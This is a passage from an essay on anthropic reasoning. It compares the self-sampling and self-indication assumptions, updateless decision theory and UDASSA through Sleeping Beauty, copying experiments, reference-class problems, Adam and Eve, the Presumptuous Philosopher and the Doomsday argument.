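*Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, an online post that takes the same approach, concludes that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday. Ordinary updating can't produce both answers. The post avoids the conflict by denying that "today is Monday" has a probability, so there is nothing for her to update.

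One commenter asked what someone should do if a choice depends on which observer they are. Dadadarren gave what they called a "simple yet unsatisfying" answer, which is that no rational choice exists if your goal is purely selfish. If your goal is the combined interest of a group whose members all follow the same decision theory, there is a rational choice, and it depends only on impartial facts. On this view, an egoist who doesn't know whether she is the chooser in Dai's case has no reason to prefer either policy, whereas an altruist has a reason to give. Once the egoist learns that she is the chooser, she can simply take the 1 unit.

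This is hard to accept in the dungeon case. If a lottery assigned the prisoners to their cells, the case is like the lanes of traffic, and a prisoner can bet on blue. If they have been there since the beginning of the universe, no process put them on an equal footing. A selfish prisoner would then have no reason to prefer a bet on blue even if 99 of the 100 cells were blue, yet she could be certain of winning if all 100 were. Another commenter suggested that a self-locating probability is just what you expect to find when you look at the label or ask Omega. Dadadarren replied that even if the answer were written on the back of a sheet of paper in front of you, you still could not give it a probability.

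### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, uses probabilities without assuming that anyone is a random draw from all observers. He argues that you should update on the fact that someone exists with all your memories, however trivial, but not on the further fact that this someone is you.

When Beauty wakes, for example, she might see a fly crawling up the wall. Her heart rate and stray thoughts will also differ at least slightly from one waking to another. Let ε be the tiny probability that a given waking would provide exactly the experiences she is having now. If the coin landed heads, these experiences had one chance to occur, with probability ε. If it landed tails, they had two chances, with a combined probability of 1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε². Since the coin is fair, her probability of heads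 is

ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1/(3 − ε)

This is almost exactly 1/3, the answer SIA gives. If both wakings were certain to feel exactly alike, ε would be 1 and the answer would be 1/2, but Neal thinks this may be impossible even in principle.

To test the result, he adds a Prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty and takes the same drug, but wakes on both days however the coin lands. If the Prince wakes and finds Beauty awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because he was certain to find her awake if the coin landed tails but had only a 1/2 chance of doing so if it landed heads. Beauty has the same information as the Prince, so it would be odd for her to disagree with him.

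Neal also describes a case without drugs. A sailor has a woman in each of two ports, and both women want a child. He tosses a coin and decides to have a child with one of them if it lands heads and with both if it lands tails. On heads, he will choose the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. You are his child, and you know all this except the order of the cities. Your mother was certain to have a child on tails and had a 1/2 chance on heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3 and you probably have a half-sibling. If you worry that you might have been the other child, Neal suggests asking your mother, who can do the same calculation about her own pregnancy.

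According to Neal, people who accept SSA but reject SIA in effect give each observer a unique "essence" and assume that everyone knows their own. On that assumption, a second waking can't raise the probability that this Beauty exists, because the other Beauty would have a different essence. He sees no reason to believe in essences unless rejecting them leads to implausible results.

This method can sometimes replace the egoist's lottery. Suppose that Dai's two copies wake in separate rooms and one of them sees a fly. "The copy who sees the fly is the chooser" is an ordinary claim about the world, and its probability is 1/2 if the fly was equally likely to be in either room. An egoist who cares about whoever sees the fly can therefore use equal chances without supposing that anything selected her. But this doesn't extend to all observers, because you remember which century you live in, and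 the probability that a medieval peasant has your memories is practically zero. The method also updates on everything you remember, which UDT requires you not to do, so it can't return an egoist to a standpoint from before she was anyone in particular.

### What repeated copying would show

Perhaps experiments could settle the matter. We trust that a coin is fair because we remember it landing heads about half the time, and someone who took part in many copying experiments would also remember how they turned out. *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) turns this idea into a game. In each round, an event with odds of 1 to N may occur. If it does, there will be N² copies of you, and if it doesn't, you stay as you are. Beforehand, you choose whether each copy gets a dollar if the event happens or you get a dollar if it doesn't.

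Suppose N is 10. Under SSA, the event keeps its probability of 1/11, so you should bet against it. Under SIA, the event gets 100 times as much weight because it leads to 100 people, so the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of your being one of the copies. Everyone who exists at the end of a round remembers it and plays the next one. Someone who started out sure of SSA but kept finding that she was one of 100 copies would be tempted to change her mind.

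The post shows that a UDT agent can behave as though it had learned from such experience. Suppose it values its copies by an even mixture of SSA's weights and SIA's. A player with these values who remembers five rounds with copying and three without will bet on copying, as she would if her memories had shifted the odds by 100 to 1 towards SIA. She hasn't updated her prior, but her choice mostly affects later copies that have a large weight under SIA and a small one under SSA, so she follows SIA. Players with the opposite record follow SSA.

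In the comments, one reader asked whether a person could use the experiment to find out which assumption was true. The reply was that if many people did so, most of the people at the end would believe in SIA, but most descendants of most of the original players would believe in SSA. For example, if 1,100 people each play one round separately with N at 10, the event will happen to about 100 of them and produce about 10,000 copies. The other 1,000 or so will not be copied. About ten in eleven people will then remember the event, although it happened to only about one in eleven of the original players. Both figures are correct, and the experiment can't determine which of them to use.

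Another commenter pointed out that suitable values for the copies could make the agent imitate almost any way of learning, including ones that break the rules of probability. The post's author acknowledged that the mixture could also include other views, such as that you continue only in your original body. The agent would then seem to learn each view from that view's own standpoint. So the game is a good model of how someone undecided between these assumptions might respond to experience, but it doesn't provide neutral evidence for any of them.

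Dai gave an example in which the frequencies that someone remembers are a bad guide to action. In each round, an experimenter turns one person into three, labelled A, B and C, and asks each to guess whether she is A. After they learn their labels, the experimenter makes a fresh copy of each, and the copy gets cake if the guess was right. The experimenter then deletes everyone except the person labelled A, who goes on to the next round. She remembers having been A in every round, but guessing "not A" is the better policy because it provides two cakes a round instead of one.

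A reader thought that changing the frequency by killing observers was cheating, since a third of all the people who learn their labels are A. That is a reasonable way to count, but it includes the deleted people because the reader decided they matter. Dadadarren goes further and denies that the frequency with which one person turns out to be the original would converge to any value.

### Concern in place of chances

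If these critics are right, an egoist can still use the chances that real random processes provide. A player whose place on the donation ladder came from a lottery should donate her $5. But an egoist would no longer have an equal chance of being each observer, so she would lose her reason to be generous to strangers whose places no lottery could have assigned her.

The other route to altruism, which begins with an agent that cares about everyone, doesn't require anyone to be a random draw. UDT uses only the prior probabilities of whole histories and a utility function that assigns a value to each. Suppose everyone with an emerald can bet $1 at even odds on which century they are in. If they all bet on the later century, 5,000 people win and three lose, so an agent that cares equally about all of them will want this policy without needing to ask which century it is in. If it cared more than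 about 1,667 times as much about each early recipient as about each later one, it would want everyone to bet on the earlier century instead.

In both cases, how much the agent cares about each person replaces the probability of being that person. This is what Dai means when he says that UDT generally turns problems of anthropic reasoning (reasoning from one's own existence as an observer) into ethical problems. You ask how much the people in each century matter, rather than how likely you are to be in the later one. Neal objects that choosing a reference class is an ethical judgement if it is anything, and so shouldn't influence our beliefs about facts. A UDT agent can agree, because its judgement about whom to count affects only its choices.

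Dai devised UDT partly to understand anthropic reasoning, but one reader complained that it mostly avoided the problem. The reader couldn't accept that anthropic problems have no definite answers, since people who were repeatedly copied would surely observe something. Dai replied that he wasn't asking anyone to settle these problems by intuition, and that his own intuitions contradicted one another, but that intuitions might be a place to start.

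The complaint has some force. Suppose you are about to be copied and know that one of the two copies will wake up in pain. You may well want to know whether to expect the pain, and an ethical judgment about how much each copy's pain matters doesn't settle that. An altruist can leave the question open because the answer wouldn't change what she does. But if an egoist cares only about her own future experiences, UDT can't rank her policies until she has decided which of the copies to count as herself.

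## Which observers count, and with what weight

Suppose an egoist accepts that she should plan as if she were a random draw from all observers. What she should do still depends on who is in the draw. Take an invented world of 10 people and 90 hens, and a new way of farming that adds 5 units of welfare to each person's life and takes 1 unit from each hen's. If she could only have been a person, a policy of farming this way is worth 5 units to her. If she could have been any animal that feels, it is worth

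10/100 × 5 − 90/100 × 1 = −0.4

and she should oppose it. It doesn't matter that hens can't follow a policy, because this egoist counts everyone she might have been.

She must also decide whether she is drawn from whole lives or from moments of experience. Suppose one policy gives everyone 40 years of life at 10 units a year, and another gives everyone 80 years at 8 units a year. If she might be any of these people, she prefers the longer life because it contains 640 units instead of 400, but if she might be any single moment and cares only about that moment, she prefers the shorter life.

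### Whether you could have been a chimpanzee

This is the reference-class problem, and it affects beliefs as well as policies. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, writes SSA and SIA in a form that shows where the class matters. Let p(*w*) be the prior probability of a world *w*, n(*w*) the number of observers in it who have exactly your evidence, and r(*w*) the number in your reference class. Your probability for *w* is then proportional to

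p(*w*) × n(*w*) under SIA

p(*w*) × n(*w*)/r(*w*) under SSA

In one of Carlsmith's examples, God tosses a fair coin. On heads, he creates one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in the jungle. On tails, he creates ten people in white rooms. You wake up as a person in a white room. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/11, because ten times as many people have your evidence on tails. SSA gives the same answer if your reference class includes chimpanzees, because on heads only one in ten members of the class is a person. If it doesn't, SSA gives 1/2.

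A UDT agent doesn't need to know whether she could have been a chimpanzee, but she may still have to decide whether to count chimpanzees' welfare. Suppose each person in a white room can buy a coupon that pays $1 on tails. An altruist who adds up welfare should pay up to 91 cents, whether or not she cares about chimpanzees, because they neither win nor lose. An altruist who averages welfare over people alone should pay up to 50 cents. If she includes the chimpanzees in the average, the lone buyer's loss on heads counts for only a tenth as much, and she should pay up to 91 cents. The averaging altruist's two prices match the probabilities that SSA gives to tails when the reference class excludes or includes chimpanzees.

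One way to try to avoid the choice is to limit the class to observers who have exactly your evidence. Then n(*w*) and r(*w*) are always equal, and SSA never changes the probability of any world that contains someone like you. Carlsmith rejects this narrowest class because, in a case like the one with the red jackets, someone would learn nothing about the coin from seeing her jacket.

Worse, as Gunter (2019) points out in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, with the narrowest reference class your orderly surroundings don't count against your being a Boltzmann brain, which is a brain that forms by chance out of disordered matter, complete with false memories. They ought to, and physicists take the possibility of such brains seriously. Gunter argues that a class that leaves out intelligent aliens may have the same defect.

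The widest class, which contains every experience, also has a problem. Gunter sees no point between a fertilised egg and an adult at which experience suddenly begins, and no natural point at which it would end if one removed pieces from the egg. The class would then include nearly all matter, and SSA would agree with SIA about any two universes of equal mass.

Carlsmith mainly objects that SSA treats you as certain to exist in any world where somebody has your evidence, and then as a random member of a class that includes beings you know you are not. Since Bostrom denies that any physical process makes this selection, Carlsmith asks what would make the resulting probabilities accurate. He also finds it odd that our expectations about humanity's future should depend on whether we could have been bacteria or brain emulations.

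SIA doesn't need a reference class. One can present it as a rule that first favours a world in proportion to r(*w*) and then applies SSA, but r(*w*) cancels out, leaving n(*w*). Carlsmith prefers SIA partly for this reason, though he isn't satisfied with the usual picture behind it, in which God pulls possible people out of a hat and you are more likely to come out if he reaches in more often. If the hat holds infinitely many people, your chance of coming out is unclear.

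### A boundary one neuron wide

A blog essay, *Disproving The Self-Sampling Assumption Using Horrifying Human Lobster Combos*, bases an objection on the vagueness of the reference class. In its thought experiment, a billion tiny changes turn a lobster into a human, and a creature enters your reference class at change number 700 million. Explorers then find sextillions of creatures underground. Scientists are 99.9 percent sure that these creatures are at exactly that stage, and give a 0.1 percent chance that they are one change short, which might mean one neuron fewer.

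Suppose there are 10²¹ creatures, and the rest of the class is about 100 billion humans. Your chance of being human was about one in 10 billion if the creatures belong to the class, and 1 if they don't. A believer in SSA should therefore put the chance that the scientists are right at about one in 10 million, solely because she isn't one of the creatures.

A defender of SSA could let membership come in degrees. The essay's author replies that enough creatures would still produce near-certainty, but this is wrong if neighbouring stages have nearly equal weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.699999999, your chance of being human is almost the same at both stages however many creatures there are, so the scientists' estimate hardly changes. The author's better reply is that if the weight is zero at one stage and positive at the next, a large enough population at the stage with positive weight will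 bring the problem back. To avoid this, the defender has to give some weight to everything down to the amoeba, and then your being human is evidence that amoebas are rare.

One reader of the essay suggested testing which observers count by imagining that you wake in a sensory deprivation tank with no memories, aware only that you exist, and asking what you might be. The reader thought that you might be any human being but could be sure you weren't a fish. An updateless egoist is supposed to choose from a standpoint much like this one, and that standpoint doesn't define who counts any more sharply.

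The boundary matters to her too. If the underground creatures are among the observers she might be, she is almost certainly one of them, and almost any small benefit to each of them outweighs any resulting harm to humanity. She can reduce this effect by supposing that a creature that barely feels has little to gain or lose. When the population is fixed, such creatures reduce the value of every policy in the same proportion and don't change the ranking. But if a policy would create them, each one still counts as a full person in the population she divides by.

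### Sampling matter instead of observers

In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik thinks the problem lies in the word "observer". Physics contains no such category, and he doubts that anyone could say whether it covers a program that prints one of its own variables, or two mirrors facing each other. He therefore tries sampling physical stuff instead of observers. You treat the piece of the universe you perceive as a random piece of everything that exists, and favour theories on which pieces like it are common.

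In his illustration, universes are made of strings of ones and zeros, and you can see three digits, 111. On one theory, 1 of the 14 possible three-digit pieces is 111, and on another 5 of 13 are, so seeing 111 favours the second theory by about 5.4 to 1, and this calculation doesn't require deciding which strings are observers.

But dividing by the size of the universe leads to new absurdities. Suppose physicists are evenly split between two theories that agree about everyone on Earth, but one adds 10¹⁰⁰ times as much space with no life in it. A follower of this rule would conclude, without doing an experiment, that the smaller universe is almost certainly the real one. Or suppose one person can press a button that destroys aeons of future empty space. Pressing it would make her own observations far more typical, so the rule implies that she will almost certainly press it.

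In February 2015 Tomasik added an ending in which he called most of his earlier reasoning partly confused. Influenced by Armstrong and Dai, he now thinks of himself as all the copies of his algorithm at once, so he doesn't need to divide probability among them. He admits he is still puzzled by a case in which 100 computers run algorithm A, two run algorithm B, and neither algorithm can tell which it is. Should each algorithm start with even odds between A and B, or weight the odds by the number of computers? An altruist can add up what happens on all 102 machines without answering this, but an egoist needs an answer, because the choice is again between two ways of defining the draw.

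### Adam and Eve

In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom tests SSA with a class that contains every intelligent observer who will ever live. Adam and Eve are the first two people. They know that if Eve conceives, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If she conceives, they will have been the first two of more than two billion people, which is extremely unlikely for a random draw. If she doesn't, they are the only people there will ever be, and their position is certain. With even odds to start with, the probability that she conceives is at most about

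(½ × 10⁻⁹) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10⁻⁹

Given SSA and this class, the serpent is right, even if Eve has excellent statistics that put the risk at one half.

In another version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve can now conceive whenever they like, and they firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of such a deer is ordinarily 1 in 10,000, but if none came, they would have a child and would again be extremely early among all humans who ever live, so Adam can rest and expect a deer.

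Bostrom denies that this gives Adam magical powers. Adam's intention doesn't cause a deer to appear, but is a sign that one will, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. An outsider with the same objective facts would still put the chance at 1 in 10,000. If someone had really tried this at the start of human history, the deer would almost certainly have stayed away, and Adam's expectation would have been reasonable but wrong. Bostrom still finds it hard to accept that this expectation is reasonable, so he wants a theory in which the reference class can vary with the observer's situation.

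Armstrong left Adam and Eve to a later paper, but an updateless agent's choice is easy to work out. Suppose embracing raises the welfare of each by 1 unit and expulsion lowers it by 10. Their welfare is 0 if they abstain, and every descendant would also have a life worth 0. The prior probability of conception is ½, and nothing the serpent says changes it.

| What Eve cares about | Value of embracing |
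|---|---|
| Eve alone | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−9) = −4 |
| The sum of everyone's welfare | ½ × 2 + ½ × (−18) = −8 |
| The average welfare of everyone who ever lives | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−18 / 2 billion) ≈ 0.5 |

An Eve who cares about her own welfare or total welfare should abstain. If she cares about average welfare, she should embrace Adam and almost ignore the risk of expulsion, as the serpent recommends. She thinks expulsion is quite likely, but the couple's suffering barely affects an average over two billion people. An Adam who cares about the average would stay in bed for a similar reason. He expects no deer, but a hungry morning followed by billions of descendants lowers the expected average by less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of an easy meal with no descendants raises it. An egoist who has an equal chance of being anyone who ever lives also judges outcomes by the average, so the argument meant to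 make her generous also leads her to take the serpent's advice.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom also devised a paradox for SIA. In it, physics leaves open whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physicists are about to run an experiment to find out. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, since the larger universe is a trillion trillion times more likely. The argument requires the larger universe to contain more philosophers too. Armstrong points out that if each universe contains only one, the larger number of observers makes no difference.

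Armstrong therefore takes one philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion (10²⁴) in the large one, and asks what bets they should accept. Suppose each can win 1 unit if the universe is large and lose *L* units if it is small. A selfish philosopher cares about a single win or a single loss, so the bet is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × *L*, and he wants even odds or better. For one who sums everyone's welfare it is worth

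½ × 10²⁴ − ½ × *L*

and he accepts odds of up to a trillion trillion to one. He has no special confidence in the large universe. He wants the bet because so many people would win it.

The even odds apply only to a psychologically selfish philosopher, who counts the lone philosopher in the small universe as himself. By Armstrong's own treatment of the coupon, a physically selfish philosopher should accept the same enormous odds as the altruist, even though he cares only about himself, if each of the 10²⁴ possible philosophers is equally likely to be the one who exists in the small universe. He then has only a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of being there to lose.

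In setting his odds, the altruist can count only the winnings of philosophers who share his aims, because the selfish ones won't choose as he does. If he also used SIA, he would count the winners twice, as Beluga's altruists did, and accept odds of 10⁴⁸ to one. Tomasik credits Adrian Hutter with the warning about double counting.

Armstrong thinks the altruist's bet is no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility when the stakes are huge and the probabilities tiny. That seems right about the first bet. But if the physicists finish their experiment and it favours the small universe by a million to one, the altruist and the physically selfish philosopher should still bet on the large one at odds of up to 10¹⁸ to one. Neither has to disbelieve the physicists, but that would be hard to tell from their bets. Carlsmith instead suggests that we consider accepting the philosopher's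 conclusion as a belief.

### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter helped originate, applies SSA to our place in human history. In a toy version, humanity will number 100 people if it dies out early and 200 if it survives, with even odds. You know you are the 60th person. A random draw from 100 people is twice as likely to pick the 60th as a random draw from 200, so the probability of early extinction rises from 1/2 to 2/3. SIA cancels this effect, because it favours the larger population by the same factor of two.

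Armstrong translates the argument into a choice between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives. The other pays £1 if some unrelated event happens that has the same probability, *p*. Let Ω be the number of people who will ever live if humanity survives and ω the number if it doesn't. An altruist who averages welfare divides each pound by the number of people, so the coupons are worth

Survival coupon: *p*/Ω

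Independent coupon: *p* × [*p*/Ω + (1 − *p*)/ω]

With *p* = 1/2 and populations of 200 and 100, these come to 0.0025 and 0.00375. She thinks both coupons are equally likely to pay, but she prefers the independent one because some of its payouts come in a world where she divides by 100 instead of 200. Someone who accepted the Doomsday argument would value the coupons at 1/3 and 1/2, the same ratio of 1 to 1.5. An altruist who sums welfare is indifferent between the two coupons.

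Armstrong calls the averager's preference a quirk of her values, not a fear of doom. Changing who gets the money tests this. If each coupon paid £1 to every person who ever lived, the average gain would be £1 whenever either coupon paid, so she would be indifferent between them. Someone who wanted the pound for herself and believed humanity was probably about to die out would still choose the independent coupon. When the money goes to one person, the averager makes the same choices as a believer in doom. She would pay for a private shelter that brought its owner 1.6 times its cost if humanity died out, while someone who cared only about that owner would want at least twice the cost.

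UDT removes the paradoxes as claims about the world, since an updateless agent never has to conclude by reasoning alone that Eve is infertile, that the universe is vast or that extinction is near. Much of the strange behaviour remains, but it now follows from her values. For an altruist this is an improvement, since she can judge averaging on ethical grounds and give it up if she dislikes what it recommends in Eden. The egoist of the equal-chances argument has less freedom. If she is certain to exist, she averages, so she follows the serpent and prefers the independent coupon. If she might not have existed, she ranks policies by the total and bets like the presumptuous philosopher. She can avoid both results only by caring about one particular person, but then she no longer has a reason to be generous to everybody else.

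### Infinitely many observers

All these calculations divide by the number of observers, which may be infinite, and Gunter thinks it most likely is. If so, the observers can't all have equal probability, because the probabilities wouldn't add up to one. SIA also makes it certain that the universe is infinite, if that is possible at all. Tomasik adds that there is no largest size of infinity, so a believer in SIA would always favor a still larger universe.

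Armstrong says that his theory can work in some cases where SSA and SIA both break down, namely when utilities are bounded or the agent has finitely many options. Bounded utilities help an altruist who can assign a finite value to each whole history. Having finitely many options doesn't help an altruist who adds up welfare if every option leads to an infinite total. Neither condition determines how likely an egoist is to be each person.

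One substitute for counting observers is measuring their density. Gunter suggests drawing a ball around some point, dividing the number of observers inside by its volume, and taking the limit as the ball grows. This limit exists if people are spread evenly, but not in every universe. Gunter describes a flat universe of alternately empty and full rings, each with the same area as everything inside it, where the density keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose instead that all the rings are evenly filled, and a policy gives 1 unit to everyone in the odd rings and takes 1 unit from everyone in the even ones. Its average effect keeps swinging between a gain of 1/3 and a loss of 1/3, so an egoist who might be anyone can't tell whether the policy is good for her.

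The other solution is to give up equal chances. UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") gives more weight to observers who can be described more simply. Dai first proposed it in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. The universal distribution is a prior that gives more weight to whatever a shorter computer program can produce, and each extra binary digit, or bit, in the program halves the weight. To apply it to observers, one imagines a program that generates a world, finds one observer in it and prints out that observer's experiences. An observer gets more weight if the instructions for finding them are shorter.

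Weights of this kind can add up to one even when there are infinitely many observers. As a simple model, suppose that people live in rooms numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the person in room *k* a weight of 1/2ᵏ. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which total 1. (A real code would need about twice as many digits for room 1,000,000 as for room 1,000, so its weights would fall more slowly.) These weights also keep the presumptuous philosopher from accepting extreme odds in favour of the larger universe. If the small universe contains only the philosopher in room 1, its total weight is 1/2. If the large one contains 10²⁴ philosophers, its total weight is almost 1, so he accepts odds of only two to one.

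The scheme has considerable drawbacks. The length of a program depends on the language, and nothing makes one language the right one. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so people who use the scheme have to guess which observers get more weight. Tomasik points out that under a close relative of UDASSA, you would be more likely to be George Washington than the fourth child of an obscure slave family of the same period, because Washington is easier to pick out. One of his readers doubts that a short program could use a concept like "president". Tomasik replies that the weights would then be arbitrary in a different way, since person number 1,000,000,000 on some list might outweigh person number 1,842,017,023 because the first number is quicker to write.

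One can read the weights as degrees of concern instead of chances, as Paul Christiano has in a similar proposal. Tomasik finds this repugnant because he thinks the same experience should matter equally however hard it is to locate. Either way, the weights change the argument for altruism. In Dai's copying case, the chooser should give only if its weight is below 2/3. If its description is one bit shorter than the other copy's, its weight is exactly 2/3 and it is indifferent. If its description is two bits shorter, its weight is 4/5 and it should keep the 1 unit.

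In the endless row of rooms, consider a policy that gives 1 unit to the person in room 1 and takes 0.9 units from everyone else. By the weights it is worth

½ × 1 − ½ × 0.9 = 0.05

so an egoist who used them as her chances would favour harming infinitely many people to benefit one. Milder weights would change the example but couldn't restore impartiality. Whatever chances one assigns to an endless list of observers, if they add up to one, some finite group must hold 99 percent of the total, and the infinitely many people outside it share the rest.
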